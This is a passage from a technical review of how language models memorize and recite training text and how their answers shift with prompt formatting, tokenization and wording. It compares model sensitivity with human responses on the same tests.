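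Highly duplicated passages may also be simpler, so a correlation between duplication and recitation doesn't prove that duplication causes recitation. To test for causation, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a training corpus, assigning each text at random to appear between 0 and 256 times. More copies led to stronger memorization, and a model with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies than one with 1 billion. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.

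Memorization also depended on when the texts appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only during the first quarter, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies over the whole run. The texts were equally frequent in each corpus, so these differences come from training, and at most one of the models can have matched its corpus on these texts.

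### Whole books in open-weight models

An average over a corpus can hide large differences between books. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of the training data for Meta's Llama models and Pythia. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters and calculated the probability of the second half of each window given the first. The table shows how much of the text of two books fell within second halves that had at least a given probability.

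| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
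| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Books3 alone can't explain this, because Pythia also trained on those two books and memorized less of them. Popular books are also quoted and copied elsewhere on the web, and the Llama model is much larger.

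Coverage is a generous measure because the windows overlap so heavily that each character lies in a dozen or more continuations, and it counts as covered if any one of them reaches the threshold. But short openings can miss a lot of memorized text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings.

Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, starting from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search and kept feeding the model its own output. When the model ended the text after a chapter, they inserted the next chapter's heading. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result scored 0.992. This is strong evidence that the network has stored the book, but it doesn't show how often the model would recite it, because beam search looks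 for the most likely text. Even if each correct token had a probability of 0.99, the chance of sampling 100,000 tokens without a deviation would be only about 10⁻⁴³⁶.

### Nearly exact recitation

Exact matching misses recitations that differ from the original by a comma or a space. A 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 for near-verbatim recitation of *The Great Gatsby*, allowing up to five token edits. It found 240 extractable passages (about 2% of those tested) for the 7-billion-parameter model, 535 (about 5%) for the 13-billion model and 4,324 (about 39%) for the 70-billion model. Exact matching would have missed 1,606 of the passages found for the largest model.

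The differences were typically in spelling and punctuation, such as a space after a dash. The corpus may contain several editions of the novel. If so, the model predicts accurately when it divides probability among them, and an exact-match test understates how well it has memorized the text.

The choice of score also makes a big difference for ordinary web text. The same study tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training corpus:

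| Score | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy extraction | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic extraction, at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For the same model and passages, the highest rate was about four times the lowest. All the rates were close to zero on articles written after the training cutoff.

### Base and instruct versions of one model

Post-training can hide most of this behavior. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the same books by measuring the share of a book's words that each version reproduced in runs of at least five words. The base version reached 92.0%, with runs of up to 2,680 words, while the instruct version reached 10.5% to 24.5%. Five-word matches on common phrases can occur by chance, which partly explains the low figures but not a run of 2,680 words.

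Further fine-tuning raised the instruct version's coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so post-training had suppressed recitation without erasing the text. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have also extracted book passages from deployed assistants. A low recitation rate in an assistant is therefore weak evidence about its base model.

### Memorized text and predictable text

A model can also reproduce a passage because the passage is easy to predict. In an extreme case, the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 2 32B Instruct repeated training text and new text equally well, so success on this task is not evidence of memorization. They propose always running the same test on comparable text that the model can't have seen.

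One test compared how often OLMo 2 32B's base version reproduced 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token continuations, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so predictability alone would account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that was in the training data after all.

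For books, Cooper and colleagues used a newer book by the same author as the comparison. They removed quotations of older works from the newer books, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel, and then found the most probable 50-token continuation in each. Llama 3.1 70B assigned these continuations probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage from an older book counted as memorized if it was more probable than the newer book's most probable continuation.

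By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce exactly within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Much of what a model has memorized can therefore be detected from its probabilities but will practically never appear in its output.

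Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use a different comparison. For an opening $p$ and a continuation $s$, they compute

$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}$$

where $P(s)$ is the continuation's average probability after 5,000 random openings from the corpus. The ratio is low for text that is likely in many places. It was 3.0 for the name in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", but 1,560 for a model of computer power supply in a product listing.

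In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that passed an ordinary extraction test had a ratio low enough to count as common text. The highest figures were for four-token names. Even among extractable 50-token passages that occur exactly once in the Pile, about 40% counted as common.

A passage that occurs only once in its exact form can still closely resemble many others, as license notices and product pages do. Wikipedia articles probably contain less text of this kind, which may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that models almost never reproduce new 50-token passages from Wikipedia. The percentages also depend on which easily predicted examples Tiwari and colleagues chose, because they set their cutoff at the average ratio for those examples.

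### When recitation is the right prediction

A much-copied passage has one likely continuation. Text that begins with the first 50 tokens of a psalm from the King James Bible usually goes on with the psalm's next words, so a model that gives those words a probability near 1 is predicting correctly. In the 2025 study, Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, gave high probabilities to only a few parts of one modern book. These were widely copied quotations, including passages from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama.

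The same can be true of a rare text if its opening is distinctive. At GPT-2's perplexity of 12.38 on human text, a particular 50-token sequence has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵, so two authors will practically never write it independently. Any document that contains it is almost certainly a copy, so the best prediction is the original's next words, unless the quotation ends there. A person with the source at hand would predict the same thing, but the model is unusual because it can do this from memory for so many documents.

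A model over-memorizes a rarely seen text when it gives that text far more probability than its frequency warrants. This is easiest to recognize when many documents share the text's opening. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus start with the same license notice, and one of them continues with a particular programmer's name and address. An accurate model gives that continuation a probability of 0.1%. A model that gives it 30% has over-memorized it by a factor of 300. An extraction test with a threshold of 0.1% would count the continuation as extractable from both models.

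One way to investigate this is to train models with and without a document. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines a document's score as the difference in how accurately the two groups of models predict it:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on }x\mid x\text{ included}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on }x\mid x\text{ left out}]$$

A psalm scores close to zero, because leaving out one copy makes little difference when many others remain. A rare document scores high if the model can predict it only after training on it. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment with 400 models found high scores mainly for unconventional text, such as tables, bullet lists, multilingual text and passages in capital letters. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025)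 proposes a stricter measure that counts a text as memorized only once the model recalls it better than it ever could by training on the rest of the data.

These measures separate rare text from common text, but a high score doesn't by itself prove over-memorization. Even an ideal learner should predict a unique document much better after reading it. To show over-memorization, researchers also need to know how often the same opening continues in other ways.

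For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues controlled the number of copies of each inserted text and removed other documents that matched it. Each distinctive opening therefore had only one continuation in the corpus, and a model that matched the corpus exactly would recite it after a single copy. The Hubble models needed more copies. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, log loss on Wikipedia passages was measurably lower after four copies, but exact recitation became detectable only at 16. The model gave these passages less probability than their frequency in the corpus would justify.

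This experiment does not test ordinary openings with many continuations, where over-memorization would matter most. With a public corpus such as the Pile, researchers could select openings that occur hundreds of times and compare each continuation's share of those occurrences with the probability the model gives it. A model that over-memorizes would regularly give rare continuations a higher probability than their share.

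### Recitation in ordinary samples

An extraction test supplies the opening of a passage and measures how likely the model is to continue it correctly. In ordinary sampling, the model must also write the opening itself, so the probability of reciting the whole passage is the probability of the opening times that of the continuation. If the continuation has a probability of 0.61 but the model would write the opening only once in a trillion samples, the whole passage appears about six times in ten trillion samples. A longer opening usually makes the correct continuation more likely, but the model is even less likely to write that opening itself.

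*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how often models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters recite training data without a prompt. About one in 1,000 generated 100-character sequences matched the training data exactly. Human writing also overlaps with existing text, so this figure is not a rate of abnormal behavior.

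They also tested directly for over-memorization by comparing how often each passage appeared in the output with how often it occurred in the corpus. In a sample as large as the corpus, a model that matched the corpus would produce each passage about as often as the corpus contains it. All the models produced training passages less often than that, and the shortfall was greatest for passages that occurred only once. The models produced a passage with ten copies in the corpus about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy, whereas an accurate model would produce it ten times as often.

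On average, then, these models gave rare passages too little probability in free generation, though individual passages could be exceptions. The models are also much smaller than those that recite entire books. Meta has not published Llama 3.1's training corpus, so outside researchers can't repeat the count for that model.

The decoder and the corpus both affect how much training text a model recites. Kandpal and colleagues found more copying at lower temperatures and with smaller values of $k$ in top-k sampling. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a corpus with duplicated passages removed reproduced about 20 times less training text than one trained on the original corpus. Many of the duplicates in web corpora are advertisements and other paragraphs that websites repeat across pages. A model that often recites these paragraphs may be matching its corpus well, even though people rarely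 write them. Other recitations start with a fault in the network, as when a model stops repeating a word and switches to training text.

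## Perturbation experiments: extreme prompt sensitivity

In a perturbation experiment, researchers change a prompt in ways that should convey almost no information about the answer, such as removing a colon, and check whether the answer changes anyway. This differs from an extraction test, where a longer opening makes a passage easier to recite because it gives the model more information.

### Measuring the spread

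These experiments usually keep the task, questions and worked examples fixed and vary the formatting, such as the separator between a label and its text, the spacing, the letter case or the numbering of list items. Some studies also reorder the examples or reword the instructions. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, generated equivalent formats from a set of rules and tried ten random ones on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tested the base models LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon 7B, along with an instruction-tuned Falcon. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but for LLaMA-2 13B it reached 76 points. In some tasks, a single edit made a large difference:

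| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Label sentences with letters instead of Roman numerals | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Put "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Put "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

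Sclar and colleagues selected these examples, each from a different task. In the first, the model sorts passages into four kinds of stereotype, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A model that scores 4.3% must have consistently favored wrong answers, perhaps by choosing a category that was rarely correct for almost every passage.

No simple rule predicts which edits help. Adding a space or using capital letters could raise accuracy in one task and lower it in another. When Sclar and colleagues made two edits in a row, accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about a third of cases, as would be expected if the three accuracies were in random order.

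The spread also grows with the number of formats tried. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. But when the researchers scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the valid options, only 11% of single edits changed accuracy by five points or more.

Newer models show the effect too. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the worked examples. They tried 30 different characters, including commas, hash signs and line breaks, on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). All the models were instruction-tuned. The table shows how much the scores varied, in percentage points.

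| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

One or two characters can account for most of the gap between a model's best and worst scores. Gemma scored 65.0% on CommonsenseQA with a question mark between examples, and between 79.0% and 81.4% with each of the other 29 characters. GPT-4o's scores on MMLU spanned 45.6 points, but would have spanned 17.6 without its two worst characters, the question mark and the colon.

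The effect is also smaller in some models. After Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on an ordinary instruction dataset, its MMLU accuracy varied by only 1.2 points across the 30 characters. Training it with randomly varied characters did not help further.

### Size and post-training

Studies disagree on whether larger or post-trained models are less sensitive. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads in all sizes of LLaMA-2 and in both versions of Falcon. Su and colleagues found the 70-billion-parameter Llama slightly steadier than the 8-billion one on MMLU but less steady on CommonsenseQA. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites earlier work on Llama 2's chat models in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion, although average accuracy improved.

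Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found a clearer trend in 50 open models. They used five templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. Instead of relying on accuracy, they measured how combinations of words in the question contribute to the model's score for the correct answer. For two words $a$ and $b$, the contribution of the combination is

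$$I_{ab}=v(a,b)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\varnothing)$$

where $v$ is the log-odds of the correct answer when the model sees only the words in brackets and the rest are masked. "Green hand", for example, means a beginner, which neither word means alone. The researchers then compared each important contribution under two templates:

$$\frac{|I-I'|}{(|I|+|I'|)/2}$$

The sensitivity score is 0 if the contribution stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. Average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. Almost every base model scored higher than its instruction-tuned version, and larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the same family. Adding one worked example also reduced sensitivity considerably.

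These averages are high even for the steadiest model. When the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important contributions still changed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two. The measure picks up internal changes that often don't affect the answer. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the accuracy studies, because larger models may have steadier internal contributions without a smaller accuracy gap between their best and worst formats.

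In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) varied the phrasing of prompts by translating them through several languages and back into English. They then divided the variation in five Llama and Gemma models' responses into a part due to the user's purpose, a part due to phrasing and a remainder. In larger models, purpose usually accounted for more of the variation, but the gains were uneven and often modest. Phrasing also accounted for more, and the remainder for less.

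### How much comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. A common shortcut on multiple-choice tests is to compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. But if a model is about to write "The correct option is B", the four letters may together have a probability of only 1%, and the most likely letter reveals little about the answer the model would give. Another shortcut is to look for an exact string, which misses correct answers that are worded differently.

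Hua and colleagues tested seven post-trained models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual heuristics and also had another model judge whether each answer matched the correct one. With heuristic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similar results on math problems, where the heuristic scoring already recognized equivalent expressions.

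This objection applies to both format studies, since Sclar and colleagues' main results and Su and colleagues' results for open models use the probabilities of answer options. The GPT-4o figure has a similar weakness, because Su and colleagues extracted the model's answers with a text-matching rule, which they had to rewrite after the first version failed. The scoring method also affected Sclar and colleagues' results. When they required the output to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single edits changed accuracy by at least five points, compared with 11% when they ranked the options.

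Better scoring does not remove the effect entirely, because a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were consistently right or wrong; on the rest, whether the model was right depended on the template. The consistent share was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert science questions. The answers were still far from random, since a model guessing independently each time among four options would be consistent on only about 3% of questions.

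Sadrieh's results help explain how a model can be sensitive to the prompt on individual examples and still have a stable average score. In four models, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the template and the example. A template that helps on one question tends to hurt on another, and these effects largely cancel out over a whole benchmark.

Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, which exaggerates the remaining changes. When two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in their probabilities can switch the output from one to the other. Under plain sampling, the same shift would hardly change how often the model gives each answer.

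All seven models had gone through post-training, so the study does not show how much of the effect remains in base models. A judge would be less useful for base models, since they may continue the page without answering. The probabilities of the options are then a reasonable measurement, provided researchers also report the options' total probability. If that total is tiny, the ranking compares continuations the model would hardly ever write.

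### Format as evidence about the document

Some prompt sensitivity is exactly what an accurate model of documents should show. A base model has to predict what comes next on a page, which depends on what kind of page it is. If $d$ stands for the kind of document, then

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_d P(d\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{answer}\mid d,\text{prompt})$$

Suppose a question is equally likely to come from an answer key or a forum post, and a header is 20 times as likely to appear in an answer key. Adding the header changes the odds from 1:1 to 20:1, so the probability that the text is an answer key rises from 50% to 95%. If the next line is correct in 90% of answer keys and 50% of forum posts, the probability of a correct answer rises from 70% to 88%. A header that is 20 times as likely to appear in a forum post would lower that probability from 70% to 52%.

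The model's chance of answering the same question correctly differs by 36 points between the two headers. This looks erratic to a user, but a person predicting the next line of an unknown page should make the same adjustment. The introduction that made Pythia 12B refuse every harmful request may have worked the same way, by making it more likely that the text was a transcript with a polite assistant.

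Kunievsky and Evans give a reason to expect small details to have such effects too. In human writing, tone and word choice often vary with the writer's personality, mood or social norms, even when the purpose is the same. A model trained on this writing will learn those associations.

Other results fit this explanation. Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity with even one worked example, perhaps because an example gives the model more evidence about the kind of document. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) combined questions with 12 templates that had the same meaning and tested small models, including the base models Pythia and GPT-2. The template usually affected the scores for the next token more than the question did, which makes sense if the template determines whether a letter, a word or a full sentence should follow.

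Liu and Chu interpret their results differently. They found that a model's internal states for two equivalent prompts move further apart from layer to layer, and they regard this as the cause of the sensitivity. To a first approximation, the effect on the log probability of the next token $y$ has the upper limit

$$|\Delta\log P(y)|\leq \|\nabla_h\log P(y)\|\,\|\Delta h\|$$

where $\Delta h$ is the difference between the internal states and the gradient measures how strongly the prediction depends on them. A large upper limit allows a large change in the prediction but doesn't show that one occurs. Forcing the two states to be equal did reduce sensitivity. But states must differ if the templates call for different next tokens, so this doesn't show that the separation is an error.

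Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the character that separated the examples. Average accuracy rose from 29.9% to 57.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, and from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU. But the spread in accuracy across separator characters did not reliably shrink. For Llama on CommonsenseQA, it grew from 29 to 46 points because some characters benefited from the extra line much more than others. This suggests that uncertainty about the format is not the main problem.

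The most extreme results are hard to explain as sound inference. If a detail makes one kind of document $r$ times as likely relative to another, it can change the probability of an answer by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt r-1}{\sqrt r+1}$$

A shift of 78 points, as in the example with the missing colons, requires $r$ to be at least 68. A colon after "passage" is unlikely to be such strong evidence. But this calculation applies to probabilities, and Sclar and colleagues counted how often the correct option ranked first. If the options were nearly tied, a small shift toward one of them could have changed the ranking on many questions.

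Differences between models are also evidence against sound inference as the main explanation. Models trained on similar web text should learn similar associations between formats and documents, so the same formats should work well for all of them. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another. In 14% of comparisons between LLaMA-2 13B and 70B, the model that led by at least two points under one format trailed by at least two under another. Different training corpora could explain some of this variation, but the two LLaMA-2 models come from the same family.

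### Prompts that end inside a token

A space at the end of a prompt can cause trouble because of how the tokenizer handles spaces. After "The capital of France is", the usual next token is " Paris", which includes the space. If the prompt already ends with a space, the tokenizer makes that space a separate token, and the model would have to continue with "Paris" alone. The tokenizer normally joins a space to the word after it, so in training text a separate space is hardly ever followed by an ordinary word. The model therefore predicts that something else comes next.

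The same thing happens when a prompt ends in the middle of a word. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the base model OLMo 2 1B gave "ld" a probability of only 0.05% after the prompt "Hello wor". After "Hello" alone, it gave " world" a probability of 3%, so adding the word's first three letters made the word 60 times less likely. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Llama model gave "g" a probability of 0.2% after "natural language processin".

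In one sense, these predictions are correct. "Processing" is a single token, so the training data always represents the word with that token. If the tokens for "process" and "in" appear instead, the word is almost certainly not "processing". The model has learned the token sequences well, but the tokenizer would never produce the prompt's sequence for the intended text.

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) traces the problem to using the wrong condition. The user means "the text starts with these characters", but the software tells the model "the text starts with exactly these tokens". The correct probability is

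$$P(\text{continuation}\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{P(\text{text starts with prompt + continuation})}{P(\text{text starts with prompt})}$$

where each term adds up all the token sequences that fit. For "Hello wor", these include sequences in which the second token is " world" or " work".

Hayase and colleagues found an efficient way to do this. Their program builds a tree of all the valid token sequences that cover the prompt and adds up their probabilities for each possible next byte (in English text, usually one character). An older fix, token healing, removes the last token from the prompt and has the model generate that part again, constrained to match the removed characters. The table shows how well two base models predicted the next character of documents cut off at random points.

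| Model and language | Method | Correct next character | Log loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, English | No correction | 29.5% | 6.94 |
| OLMo 2 1B, English | Token healing | 71.6% | not measured |
| OLMo 2 1B, English | Byte-level method | 81.6% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base, Chinese | No correction | 32.8% | 5.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base, Chinese | Token healing | 49.2% | not measured |
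| Qwen3 1.7B Base, Chinese | Byte-level method | 52.7% | 3.43 |

Each model's weights are the same in every row, so its learned distribution already contained the better predictions. The worse predictions came from how the software converted the prompt into tokens. When prompts ended at a token boundary, OLMo's loss was 0.85 bits per character, almost the same as with the byte-level method.

About 80% of random cuts fall inside a word, so they make the problem look more common than it is in everyday English. English users can mostly avoid it by ending the prompt with a complete word and no trailing space. In other kinds of text, ending with a complete word isn't enough to avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues found that between 14% and 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia articles fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, more than half of the boundaries that follow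 punctuation marks fall inside a token with most tokenizers.

To measure the effect, they asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition, which ended after a complete word but in the middle of a token. In German, for example, the prompt might stop after *Ei* ("egg") in *Eigelb* ("egg yolk"). A person copying the sentence would write the rest of the word. The models' accuracy fell by 60% to 95% compared with prompts that ended at a token boundary, and the correct next token was about a thousand times less likely. Larger models did no better. An exact correction like Hayase and colleagues' raised accuracy to 100%.

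### Unusual splits of ordinary text

Researchers can also split a whole prompt, not just its end, into tokens in a way that the tokenizer never would, while leaving every character the same. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 benchmarks, using either random splits or one token per character. The table shows how much of their normal performance three instruction-tuned models kept.

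| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Unusual splits can even help. Grouping the digits of long numbers from the right, as people do with thousands separators, raised Llama's accuracy on addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Base models did much worse. Given questions split into single characters, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 wrote text in which at most 32% of the words were among the 10,000 most common English words. A request for a recipe led to phrases such as "enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome". The model had apparently identified that the question was about having guests, but it misspelled common words.

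Zheng and colleagues conclude that base models treat the odd splits as misspellings and imitate them. That inference is reasonable given the training data, because a tokenizer usually keeps a correctly spelled common word whole but has to break a misspelled one into smaller pieces, and a text with many misspellings usually continues with more of them. The inference fails here because the pieces spell the words correctly, and a human reader would see only the correct spelling.

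Most of the improvement appears in the first stage of post-training, when the model learns from examples of instructions and responses. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model on several variants of the data. They found that it was important to put the instruction and the response in separate conversation turns. A base model continues the same document, so it keeps the document's style, while a post-trained model replies to a message and doesn't have to copy the sender's spelling. This difference also matters for glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues repaired most of them with substitute splits, but only in post-trained models. A base model might imitate the unusual splits instead.

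### Telling sound inference from error

A change in a model's answer can't show by itself whether the model drew a sound conclusion from the format. For that, researchers need to know how much the same change in format matters in real documents. They could take a base model with a public corpus, such as Pythia, and two formats that are both common there, for instance "Question:" and "Q:". For each format, they would find the pages that use it and count how often a correct answer follows. They would then put the same questions to the model in both formats and compare the two shifts:

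$$\text{excess shift}=\big[P_M(\text{correct}\mid A)-P_M(\text{correct}\mid B)\big]-\big[P_C(\text{correct}\mid A)-P_C(\text{correct}\mid B)\big]$$

Here $P_M$ is the model's average probability of a correct answer, $P_C$ is the share of corpus pages with a correct answer, and $A$ and $B$ are the formats.

If correct answers follow on 80% of pages with one format and 78% of pages with the other, the model's probability of a correct answer should also change by about two points. If it changes by 40 points, about 38 of them are error. With 2,000 pages per format, the standard error of the corpus difference would be at most 1.6 points, so a 38-point discrepancy would be easy to detect.

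The pages have to contain comparable questions, since the prompts keep the questions fixed. If writers tend to use "Q:" for easier questions, a raw count would confuse the effect of format with the effect of difficulty. The model's probabilities should also come from a byte-level method, so that the effect of a badly placed token boundary isn't mistaken for a reaction to the format.

Formats that hardly occur in the corpus, such as double colons without a space, may appear on too few pages for a comparison. Training barely constrains the model's predictions for these formats, as with tokens that never occur. Researchers could instead train several models on the same corpus from different random starting values. If a change in format shifts the models' answers in different directions, the corpus can't be the reason, because it is the same for all of them. Agreement between the models would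 be weaker evidence that the corpus is the reason, since they could share an error from their common design.

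## Comparison with people on the same tests

Corpus counts can show whether a model overreacts to a format, but researchers have to give people and models the same altered prompts to find out whether people react to it too.

### Altered instructions

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* because earlier work had only assumed how people would respond. Participants judged whether one sentence followed from another. Between the two sentences, they saw a proper instruction, an irrelevant remark or a request to do something else.

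People ignored irrelevant text about as well as models did. When the prompt included a complaint about Middle English inflections, people gave the right answer 79% of the time and the four models between 67% and 83%. People and models differed more when the instruction asked for another task. Asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored zero on the original task, while GPT-4 and T0++ kept doing the original task and scored 100%. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4's scores were the closest to people's. Models can therefore react too little to a change in meaning as well as too much to a change in form, though these four were instruction-tuned rather than base models.

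*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested smaller changes. People and five instruction-tuned models rated how offensive a text was, or chose the emotion it expressed, under a base prompt and nine variants. Ten people answered each combination of text and prompt, and nobody saw two versions of the same task. Each model answered 100 times. The researchers compared the answers to each variant with those to the base prompt using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. The table shows some of the results for offensiveness.

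| Change to the prompt | People | Five models | Significant effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 | No |
| Capital letters in the labels | 0.30 | 0.11–0.45 | No |
| Typos in the labels | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 | No |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 | Yes |
| Finer or coarser labels | 0.35 | 0.35–0.57 | Yes |

The average divergence over both tasks was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but most of the human figure is probably noise, so the gap is not good evidence that people are more sensitive. Ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution, so two groups of ten would differ even if they had read the same prompt. That explains why a new conjunction produced a divergence of 0.31 without a significant effect. The standard deviation across prompt changes is more informative, and it was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. Some of the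 models' variation may come from the decoder, since a temperature of 0.6 exaggerates small preferences.

People did respond to some changes, and eight of the eighteen comparisons were significant. In the emotion task, replacing the labels with synonyms had the largest effect both on people and on all five models. A request to be careful changed people's answers about emotions but hardly affected the models. The study did not test punctuation changes on people, so it has no human comparison for the missing colons that moved LLaMA-2's accuracy by 78 points, though such a large effect on people would be very surprising.

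### Wording and order in surveys

Survey researchers have long known that people give different answers to equivalent questions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) traces the finding to a 1981 book by Schuman and Presser. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models show five of these effects, including people's tendencies to agree with whatever statement they are given, to treat "forbid" and "not allow" differently, and to favor options near the top of the list in written surveys. The researchers built 2,578 pairs of questions from an American opinion survey and drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. They tested nine models, including three base versions of Llama 2.

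No model showed all five effects, and every model changed its answers significantly when the questions contained typos or scrambled letters, although earlier research had found that these errors don't affect people's answers. The 70-billion-parameter base model came closest to the human pattern, but misspellings still affected it in three of the five question sets. The results suggest that post-training made the Llama 2 models less like human survey respondents. Chat versions reacted less than base versions to the changes that influence people and more to misspellings, by 81% on average where both versions showed a significant effect.

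Tjuatja and colleagues did not question people themselves. They compared the direction, but not the size, of each model's change with published findings. People are also not entirely immune to typos, since misspelled labels changed their answers in Li, Papay and Klinger's emotion task.

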